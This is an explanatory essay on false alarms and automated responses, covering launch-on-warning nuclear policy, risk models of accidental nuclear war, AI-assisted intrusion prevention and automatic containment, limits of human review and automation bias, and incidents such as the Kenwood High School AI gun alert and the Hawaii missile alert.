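A false alarm can cause a nuclear war directly only if a country is willing to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before any incoming warhead has landed. Some writers use this term only for a launch based on one type of sensor, and "launch under attack" for one that requires two. Wright notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that American war plans include the option. The Soviet Union considered it but chose to rely on weapons that would survive an attack. Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed it since 2020, and a 2024 revision extended the wording to massive attacks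 by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant mainly to make an attacker uncertain.

Under the threshold rule, launching on warning requires almost complete certainty. *F* is enormous because launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. *B*, the net harm averted by launching at once instead of waiting for the first explosions, is small because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. A launch might destroy weapons the enemy had held back, but it would also kill vast numbers of people. If *F* is 1,000 times *B*, the threshold is 99.9%. If launching at once averts no net harm, no probability is high enough to justify it.

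If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of about a billion to raise that chance to 99.9%. Even a system that detected every attack would have to give false alarms on no more than one day in a billion. Showing this from the system's record alone would take about three billion days, or eight million years, without a false alarm.

Supporters of launch on warning reply that its main benefit is deterring an attack. An enemy that believes it could destroy the country's missiles in their silos may be tempted to strike first, but it has less to gain if it expects those missiles to be launched before its own arrive. The threshold rule leaves out this benefit when it covers only the decision made after a warning. A government choosing a policy should ask whether the option to launch on warning reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack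 by more than it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch, assuming that either would lead to an equally destructive war.

Wright doubts that it does. In 2015, losing all 450 American land-based missiles would still have left about 1,050 warheads on submarines, and an enemy deterred by 1,500 warheads would be very unlikely to ignore 1,050. Officials also argued that taking missiles off alert could start a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright answers that this race would not happen if the war plans no longer included launching on warning.

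Wright compares numbers of warheads, but an attack could also kill the leaders or cut their communications with the submarines. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could quickly destroy much of the ground-based warning and command system. This is the better argument for acting fast, but a country can also respond by making its command system harder to destroy. The Soviet Union built backup command centres and rockets that could transmit launch orders. If enough weapons and a means of commanding them would survive an attack, leaders can wait for proof.

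### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled how long it takes to resolve a false alarm and how long leaders have to decide in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, they concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This probability is per crisis, not per year, and it depends on the launch-on-warning assumption.

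In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a mistaken warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch. For example, a false alarm must occur, officers must refer it to the country's leaders, and the leaders must decide to launch. They assumed that false alarms occur at random, at rates based on American data from 1977 to 1983. They used 2% as the most likely value for the yearly probability of a US-Russia crisis and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

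Because many inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values:

| Could leaders launch by mistake outside a crisis? | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| No | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

A yearly probability of 0.9% would mean about a 36% chance of such a war in 50 years. The lowest value in the first row's range would mean about a 1% chance. The highest value, 7% a year, is hard to reconcile with history because it would have meant only about a 6% chance of avoiding a mistaken launch from 1975 to 2013.

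The model's most important input, the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning, is also one of its least certain. For calm periods, the model estimates this chance from a single case, the Norwegian rocket, when leaders did not launch. With so little data, the method gives an average chance of one in three that they would launch next time. For crises there were no cases, so the model treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures are similar to American ones. If Russia would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, as Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would have done, the risk from its side is lower. On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they left out many ways the system could fail.

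The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median yearly probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both secretly lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to about 0.5%. These comparisons also depend on the model's assumptions, but less than the yearly probabilities do.

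### AI in nuclear warning

Computers already help process sensor data in American warning systems, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways AI could improve these systems. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to recognise false missile tracks from an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or detect readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

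Combining the data could weaken the two-sensor rule. If one AI model interprets both satellite and radar data, an error in the model can affect both interpretations, as with the shared computer in the first example. If the model also takes political tension into account, officers who raise their own estimate because of that tension will count it twice. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's processed results with data directly from sensors. A new system should preserve that comparison by sending officers the sensor data through a separate route.

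Agahi also warns that AI may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov relied on such context in 1983. AI warning software is also difficult to test because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Software that removes more false tracks in tests might also remove the track of a real missile that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

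Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may find a threat more believable if no person can hesitate to carry it out, but then no person can stop a response to a false alarm. Soviet planners discussed an automatic launch mode in the 1980s and considered telling the enemy when it was on. According to Podvig, the leadership did not support automatic launch, and the system never operated that way.

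Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision is not enough if that person sees only the AI system's conclusion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are already adding AI to nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would require whoever authorises a launch to first see evidence, not processed by the AI system, that an attack is under way.

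## Choosing what a machine may do alone: intrusion prevention

People decide how to respond to a missile warning, but software that protects computer networks often responds by itself. Break-ins are common, many responses are easy to reverse, and an attack at night may do its damage before anybody reads the alert. Security staff therefore have to decide in advance which actions the software may take alone.

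### What changes when a detector starts to block

An intrusion detection system can work from a copy of the network's traffic, so its mistakes don't interrupt anyone directly. To turn it into an intrusion prevention system, administrators route the traffic through it or give it control of firewalls and accounts. According to Scarfone and Mell, they can usually choose which types of alert lead to blocking. The same product may therefore block traffic that matches a well-known attack but only report an unusual login.

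This change makes the detector's false alarms more harmful without making it more accurate. At its lowest threshold, CrowdStrike's detector of suspicious directory queries gave each customer about one false alarm a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check it, the customer loses ten minutes of work. If the software also cuts the user's computer off from the network for five hours, the customer loses about 30 times as much work time. Blocking also prevents more damage when the alarm is true, because it takes effect sooner, so both *F* and *B* go up.

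Many alerts are too unreliable to justify automatic blocking. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of security alerts related to companies' use of AI were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. A company that blocked the activity behind every such alert would interrupt about 16 harmless tasks for each real risk it stopped. The number of these alerts grew almost eightfold between February and June 2026.

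### An escalation ladder for a network

With an escalation ladder, a weak alarm leads to a mild response, and severe responses require strong evidence. A company might use these eight steps:

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Time to undo | Evidence required | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Storage space, some loss of privacy | None needed | Anything unusual | Software |
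| Alert an analyst | Minutes of the analyst's time | None needed | A sign more common in attacks than in normal use | Software |
| Ask for proof of identity | Seconds of the user's time, or a lockout if they have lost their phone | Seconds | One moderately strong sign | Software |
| Slow the traffic | Delays for everyone who shares the connection | Seconds | Traffic far above its normal level | Software |
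| Block a connection or account for a limited time | Lost work or lost sales until the block ends | Minutes | A pattern that harmless activity rarely produces | Software, up to an hourly limit |
| Isolate a machine | One person cannot work, or many if it is a server | Minutes, once somebody notices | Agreement between detectors that use different evidence | Software for a workstation, an analyst on call for a server |
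| Shut down a service | Everyone who depends on it loses it | Minutes to hours | A confirmed intrusion that milder steps cannot contain | The manager responsible for the service |
| Delete files or wipe a machine | Permanent loss if there is no backup | Hours, or never | An investigator's findings and a tested backup | Two people, after the investigation |

The threshold for each step depends on how it compares with the next milder one. Suppose an attack through a workstation would make a company lose 100 hours of work. Blocking the suspicious connection interrupts an employee's work for one hour and prevents 60% of the damage if the attack is real. Isolating the machine interrupts the employee's work for five hours and prevents 90%. Isolation therefore adds four hours of interruption but saves 30 more hours of work if the attack is real, so it is the better choice when the probability of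 an attack is above 4 ÷ 30, or about 13%.

Now suppose the machine is a server that 200 people need, and an attack through it would do the same damage. Isolating it for an hour loses 200 hours of work, twice as much as the attack would, so isolation would be wrong even if the attack were certain. The same action can therefore belong on different steps for different machines.

The time it takes to undo a mistaken action includes the time before somebody notices it. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a trackr.live blog post about Microsoft's security software, warns that if the software wrongly isolates a user's machine, the user may be unable to reach anyone for 90 minutes, even though an operator can reverse the isolation. Companies that allow automatic isolation should give employees a way to report it that doesn't depend on the isolated computer.

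Designers can also make a severe step milder. Most antivirus products move a suspicious file to quarantine, a folder where it cannot run, instead of destroying it. WatchGuard's *Manage Quarantined Files* describes a product that keeps malicious files in quarantine for seven days if it cannot clean them, and suspicious files for 30 days. The product automatically restores files that turn out to be harmless.

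### When security software attacks the wrong target

Quarantine is reversible only if the computer still works without the file. On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an update meant to detect a virus that attacks Windows system files, but it identified a genuine system file, svchost.exe, as malicious. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, computers crashed, lost their network connections or restarted endlessly, whether the software had deleted the file or only quarantined it.

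McAfee said the error affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. It refused to say how many computers that was, but some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000. Each needed about 30 minutes of manual repair, or 150,000 hours in total if that guess was right. eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reports that people who searched online for help found malicious websites among the top results.

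McAfee traced the failure to a recent change in its testing environment, which let the faulty update through. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) adds that the problem apparently affected only one version of Windows XP, and only when a scanning option that was off by default had been turned on. Testing can easily miss a fault that appears in only one unusual configuration.

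Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, has made similar mistakes more recently, with milder effects. In November 2025 it raised false alarms about svchost.exe and another Windows program. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) told staff and students to expect repeated notifications and possibly a webcam that didn't work.

On 30 April 2026, another faulty update led Defender to treat root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Windows uses these certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* says Defender removed them from the list of certificates Windows trusts. Microsoft corrected the update, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told customers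 that the correction should restore the certificates automatically. Affected McAfee customers could not recover this way because many of their computers could no longer get online or stay running.

A wrongful block can also affect a whole service without damaging any computer. On 2 September 2026, Defender blocked links to Google Search in emails and in Microsoft's messaging service, Teams. The block lasted about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*.

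The IT company Mechdyne describes how, after an update, security software mistook parts of a remote management tool for a threat and cut the affected machines off from the network. Mechdyne's staff did not know at first whether the alarm was false or attackers had tampered with the tool. They could still manage the machines because the isolation left one port open. Any automatic isolation should preserve such a route.

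### A crash without a false alarm

The outage of 19 July 2024 was larger than any of these, but it began with a faulty update rather than a false alarm. CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that helps its software recognise new attacks, and the file caused a memory error that crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million computers had received it and crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

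The software had not mistaken anything harmless for an attack, so the outage would not appear in its false-alarm rate. A customer deciding whether to install software with deep access to a computer should consider the risk of such outages separately, since better detection does not reduce it.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike (2024) explains that these precautions did not cover the faulty file, which was a different kind of content meant for rapid response. The company had released that file relying on tests from March. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company afterwards added more release stages and checks for such files.

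### AI systems that contain attacks without approval

Some security software now uses AI to decide when to cut off an account or a machine. In Microsoft's version, called automatic attack disruption, models combine signals from email, user accounts and devices into one incident. The software identifies the accounts and machines the attacker controls, and disables or contains them. In May 2026 Microsoft began a trial that lets the software isolate workstations too, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

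Microsoft describes how this worked at QNET, a direct-selling company where a user had opened a malicious file. Two of Defender's detection methods raised alarms in the same second. The software took 102 seconds to combine the alarms and choose a response, 14 to start isolating the computer and 12 to finish. After these 128 seconds, the computer could communicate only with Defender, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity.

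Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for containment, which it measured itself using data from real networks. To decide whether each action was correct, it combines the output of machine learning models, signals from other products and the judgement of experts. Some of this evidence resembles the evidence that led the software to act, so an error in a model could cause a wrongful isolation and then make that isolation look correct.

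High precision doesn't guarantee a high hit rate. In the workstation example, isolation was worthwhile at a probability of 13%. A system that acts only when nearly certain probably leaves many real attacks for analysts to handle.

An average precision also does not show whether mistakes happen together. If the software isolates 10,000 machines in a year, 100 of them wrongly, its precision is 99%. Those 100 mistakes might be spread across 100 companies over the year, or they might all affect a single hospital on one morning.

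Independent tests use staged attacks, so they cannot confirm a product's precision on real networks, but they can reveal products that block harmless activity. In 2024 the American research organisation MITRE included 20 harmless cases in its detection tests and 30 in its blocking tests, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024). MITRE's William Booth said some products had a higher false-positive rate than detection rate. By the rule of three, even a product that passed all 30 blocking cases could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

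In the 2025 round, one test consisted entirely of harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from three of the 11 participating companies blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, in which an attacker changed a login system's settings, because the changes were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's normal work. Blocking such changes automatically would therefore be risky.

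Microsoft took part in 2024 but not in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew because the tests took too many resources. The article also quotes a warning that any company boasting of a 100% result may have used unrealistic settings.

In September 2026 the testing company AV-Comparatives announced that 11 of 14 products had passed its prevention and response test, according to PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a new programme run by the British company SE Labs.

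### Whether people are too slow to approve

Microsoft argues that attackers can do serious damage while the software waits for a person to act. It describes an earlier attack in which intruders tried to encrypt a company's files about half an hour after they began. Defender had already contained the account they were using, and it also contained the other accounts they switched to later that day.

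An attentive analyst could respond within half an hour during the day, but perhaps not at night. At the supercomputing institute, nobody noticed one alert before dawn for more than three hours. Attackers also use automation. According to PR Newswire's release, a state-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign before Anthropic stopped it in September 2025.

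These examples support automatic action, but Microsoft selected them from its own successes, and nobody knows what an analyst would have done instead. Defences can also fail for reasons other than slow approval. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, broke into two organisations and took control of central parts of both networks. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. Automatic containment would have helped the second team only if its software had recognised the attack.

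Precision mainly determines how much extra damage a delay must do to justify automatic action. Suppose a person would reject every false alarm but take half an hour to decide, and each wrongful isolation wastes five hours of work. At a precision of 99%, automatic isolation makes one mistake for every 99 real attacks it stops. Acting at once is better if the half-hour delay would add damage equal to more than about three minutes of lost work per attack. For the AI-related alerts, with about 94 false alarms for every six real risks, the delay would have to add the equivalent of almost 80 hours of lost work per real risk.

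If Microsoft's figure is roughly right, software should be allowed to isolate a single workstation without human approval. The worst wrongful blocks came from updates that reached many computers at once, so they don't weaken this conclusion much, but they are a good reason to require approval for mass actions. An administrator who saw a request to remove the same Windows file from a thousand computers would probably have suspected the update.

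A company can also let the software act first and ask a person to review the action soon afterwards. The attack stops at once, and the reviewer has time to investigate. This works for isolating a workstation but not for wiping it.

### Safeguards and their limits

Scarfone and Mell recommend starting with a trial on a few sensors, with blocking switched off. Many products have a simulation mode for this purpose, and Microsoft tests new detectors in a similar way. However, a trial reveals only the false alarms that occur while it is running. A two-week trial could easily miss the large file transfers of a monthly maintenance job. It also can't test later updates, such as those behind the McAfee and DigiCert errors.

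**Gradual release.** A supplier can send each update to a small group of computers and check for problems before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, and stopped there, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than eight million. The first group must be large and varied enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one computer in 200, a random group of 100 has a 61% chance of including no affected computers, and a group of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. Waiting also leaves most customers unprotected against a new attack for longer, so an urgent update may justify waiting minutes instead of days.

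Administrators can keep a list of critical machines that are exempt from automatic action. Microsoft allows this but advises against it, because the software does less to stop an attacker on an exempt machine. A list that protected Windows system files would have prevented the McAfee failure, but the virus that McAfee was trying to detect attacks those same files. An exemption should therefore cover only the severe steps of the ladder, so that the software still raises an alert. Lists also go out of date, and Scarfone and Mell advise checking every entry regularly.

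**Blocks that expire.** Microsoft's isolation ends automatically after a set time, which limits the harm if nobody reviews it. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, an older practical guide, recommends blocking a single connection where possible and keeping any block on a network address short, because the address may soon belong to somebody else. But a patient attacker can wait for the block to end. Software can make each repeated block longer, or keep a machine isolated if it still shows signs of an attack, but a persistent false alarm then also causes a longer block.

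A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from false alarms. If a company with 5,000 computers lets its software isolate at most 20 an hour without approval, a faulty update could cut off only 20 machines in the first hour instead of all 5,000. But if a real attack reached 200 machines in that hour, the software would leave 180 of them connected. The software should therefore alert someone immediately when it reaches the cap and keep using milder steps in the meantime. Suppliers also need a cap across all their customers, since 20 wrongful isolations at each of 10,000 companies would add up to 200,000.

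Designers also have to decide what happens when the security system breaks down. A system that fails open lets traffic through unchecked, while one that fails closed stops all traffic. The choice depends on whether an interruption or an unchecked attack would do more harm. A hospital would usually want its patient records to stay available, while a company might prefer to close a remote connection to dangerous machinery.

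Failing open gives attackers a reason to break the security system, and failing closed lets a minor fault stop everyone's work. CrowdStrike's software in effect failed closed, because the whole computer stopped. When an update is faulty, the software can often do better than either by rejecting the new file, returning to the last version that worked and reporting the problem, which keeps the computer and most of its protection running.

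## Putting a person between the alarm and the action

Companies, schools and governments often have a person check an alarm before anyone acts on it. The check helps only if the reviewer can tell true alarms from false ones, has time to do so, and can stop the response to a false one.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an analyst reviews the 1,009 flagged logins in the login example, approving 90% of the true alarms and rejecting 95% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to 14%. The hit rate falls from 90% to 81% because the analyst wrongly rejects some true alarms. Review can't raise the hit rate, since the analyst never sees the thief the detector missed. It can only make a lower detector threshold practical, which means more alarms to review.

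A reviewer who sees only the risk score can do no better than the score, while one who phones the account's owner has evidence that the software lacked. A reviewer who looks at the same camera image as the software falls between these cases, since a person may notice the setting, but a blurred image can mislead both the reviewer and the software.

Reviewers also need the authority to say no. If an employer punishes reviewers for missed threats but never for needless responses, they are safest approving everything. Reviewers also need a way to stop a response that has already started. The Americans lacked one in June 1980, when bomber crews stayed on alert long after NORAD had found no missiles.

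### Whether there are enough reviewers

The daily workload is the number of alarms multiplied by the minutes each one takes to review. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take 168 hours. If an analyst can spend six hours a day on reviews, the service needs 28 analysts.

Three reviewers would have only 18 hours a day between them. They could check 108 alarms properly, at ten minutes each, and if those were chosen at random they would include about one of the nine thieves. Or they could give every alarm about a minute, which isn't long enough to phone anybody. If they take ten minutes per alarm and skip none, the backlog grows by about 900 alarms a day.

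Matching the average workload isn't enough either, because alarms arrive irregularly. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives these waits for one reviewer who takes ten minutes per alarm on average:

| Alarms per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
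| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

An attacker who needs half an hour to encrypt a company's files would often finish before a reviewer who receives five alarms an hour opened the case. Idle time among reviewers keeps the wait for review short, though a manager who sees them idle for a third of the day may be tempted to cut the team.

Reducing the number of alarms usually costs less than hiring analysts. If the login service first asks every flagged user for a second password, only about 47 fail. It can lock those accounts at once and have two analysts review the locks, which takes about eight hours in total.

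### How false alarms change behaviour

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in laboratory experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers of a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. The second warning produced weaker bodily signs of fear. Other experiments in the series varied the probability of the threat and the pacing of the warnings, and tested whether explaining a false alarm restores credibility. However, weaker fear does not necessarily make a person less likely to act, and the volunteers had little else to do while waiting for the shock.

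In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), participants worked on another task while alarms went off. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Matching is a poor strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a random quarter of them, they miss three quarters of the real threats. Under the threshold rule, they should respond to all of these alarms or none, depending on how much harm comes from missing a real threat and how much from responding to a false alarm, unless they have another way to tell the alarms apart.

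A warning system also affects people while it is silent. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, Meyer (2004) separates compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system for faults. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both and did more damage to overall performance. A designer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more threats may therefore lose some of the gain when extra false alarms make people trust the system less.

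In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies to find out how reliable an aid has to be to help. Below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

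These figures don't apply to rare threats, because reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, and the experiments made faults fairly common. By this measure, the login detector is about 99% reliable even though 99% of its alarms are false, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% reliable.

Reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Real threats are about as rare for an analyst whose alarms are 99% false. Mixing in staged attacks makes targets less rare and lets the supervisor count how many of the staged attacks the analyst misses.

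### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they offer a test of whether the cry-wolf effect matters outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. After adjusting for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

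Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) came to a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false warnings in a county didn't predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents had little idea what that share was and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are.

Deaths are a better measure than survey answers about sheltering. But the survey weakens the obvious explanation for the deaths, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over a false-alarm record they don't know. Areas with many false warnings may differ in some way that the casualty study didn't capture. False alarms probably reduce trust more among people who see dozens of alarms a day and learn exactly how often they are true.

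### What security analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Security analysts review alarms before anyone acts on them. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor company networks, and interviewed 21. The practitioners said most alarms were false and someone had to check them by hand.

When the interviewers asked further, many of these "false positives" turned out to be benign triggers, such as an administrator running an unusual program. About half of the alerts at the supercomputing institute were also benign triggers. The 99% is an analyst's informal description of the workload, and nobody measured it. The analysts wanted alarms to come with an explanation and information about the organisation, so that they could dismiss benign triggers quickly.

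Analysts now also get help from language models. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain a command or improve the wording of a report, which shortens each review, and they decided what to do about the alarms themselves.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

A reviewer who accepts a machine's wrong answer shows automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

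Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The half who received advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other half.

People can also ignore a machine that is more accurate than they are. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged uncertain signals with an aid that gave a verdict and a degree of certainty. An aid of that quality would be right in about 93% of cases if signals were present half the time. Participants combined the aid's verdicts with their own judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

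A reviewer may approve whatever the machine flags or discard good warnings, and an organisation can't tell which without testing. It can plant both false alarms and realistic threats, then count how often reviewers approve the false alarms and dismiss the threats. It can also have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's output, though this takes more time per case.

### The Kenwood High School alert

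On 20 October 2025, armed police detained four teenagers outside a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of an AI alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The school district uses software from the company Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
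| 7:04 | Omnilert sends an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student had been eating crisps. According to Matthews's (2026) summary of the students' lawsuit in *What is Omnilalert?*, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on. The officers then drew their guns, made the four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

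Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, where the cancellation was easy to overlook. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district says that staff other than its safety reviewers get alerts only "for awareness purposes", but nothing prevented one of them from acting.

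The inspector general also reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. The lawsuit describes the small share of alerts that required a call as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. But a 90% probability is hard to reconcile with these figures unless most other alerts had much lower scores.

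The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. That fairly describes the first two minutes, when reviewers caught the error. But the district had bought a system for deciding when to send armed police, and that evening it sent them to four unarmed teenagers.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software examines objects and does not consider race. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather doubts the finding. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that ignores race can still make more errors with darker skin or in certain lighting. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would test for that, but it would not show whether the principal would have treated white students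 differently.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*, quotes their complaint that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a procedure that allowed only its safety staff to validate an alert and notify the police, but it had no way to enforce that procedure. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the promised training in person, because the district had no attendance records.

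### A gun the cameras did not show

In January 2025 the same company's software failed to detect a handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed another student and then himself. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. The software did detect the guns of the police who responded. An injured student has sued, alleging that Omnilert failed to disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

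No reviewer could have corrected this miss, because there was no alert to review. A school that takes the absence of an alert to mean that nobody has a gun is relying on the software in Meyer's sense, and should know which parts of the building the cameras don't cover.

Making such a system more sensitive can increase false alarms. After a scanner from another company, Evolv, missed a knife later used in a stabbing, a school district in Utica, New York, raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the rate of false alarms doubled. In a 30-day trial in New York's subway, Evolv's scanners found 12 knives and no guns and gave 118 false alarms, a precision of 9%. Weapon detection does sometimes work. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms.

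### Retracting an alarm

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 began with a person. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency believed that an attack was real and sent a warning to phones and broadcasters across the state. The Federal Communications Commission reconstructed what followed in a report later that year:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones display a warning of an incoming missile, adding that it is not a drill |
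| 8:09 | The governor learns that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops phones that have not yet received it from doing so |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | Phones display a correction |

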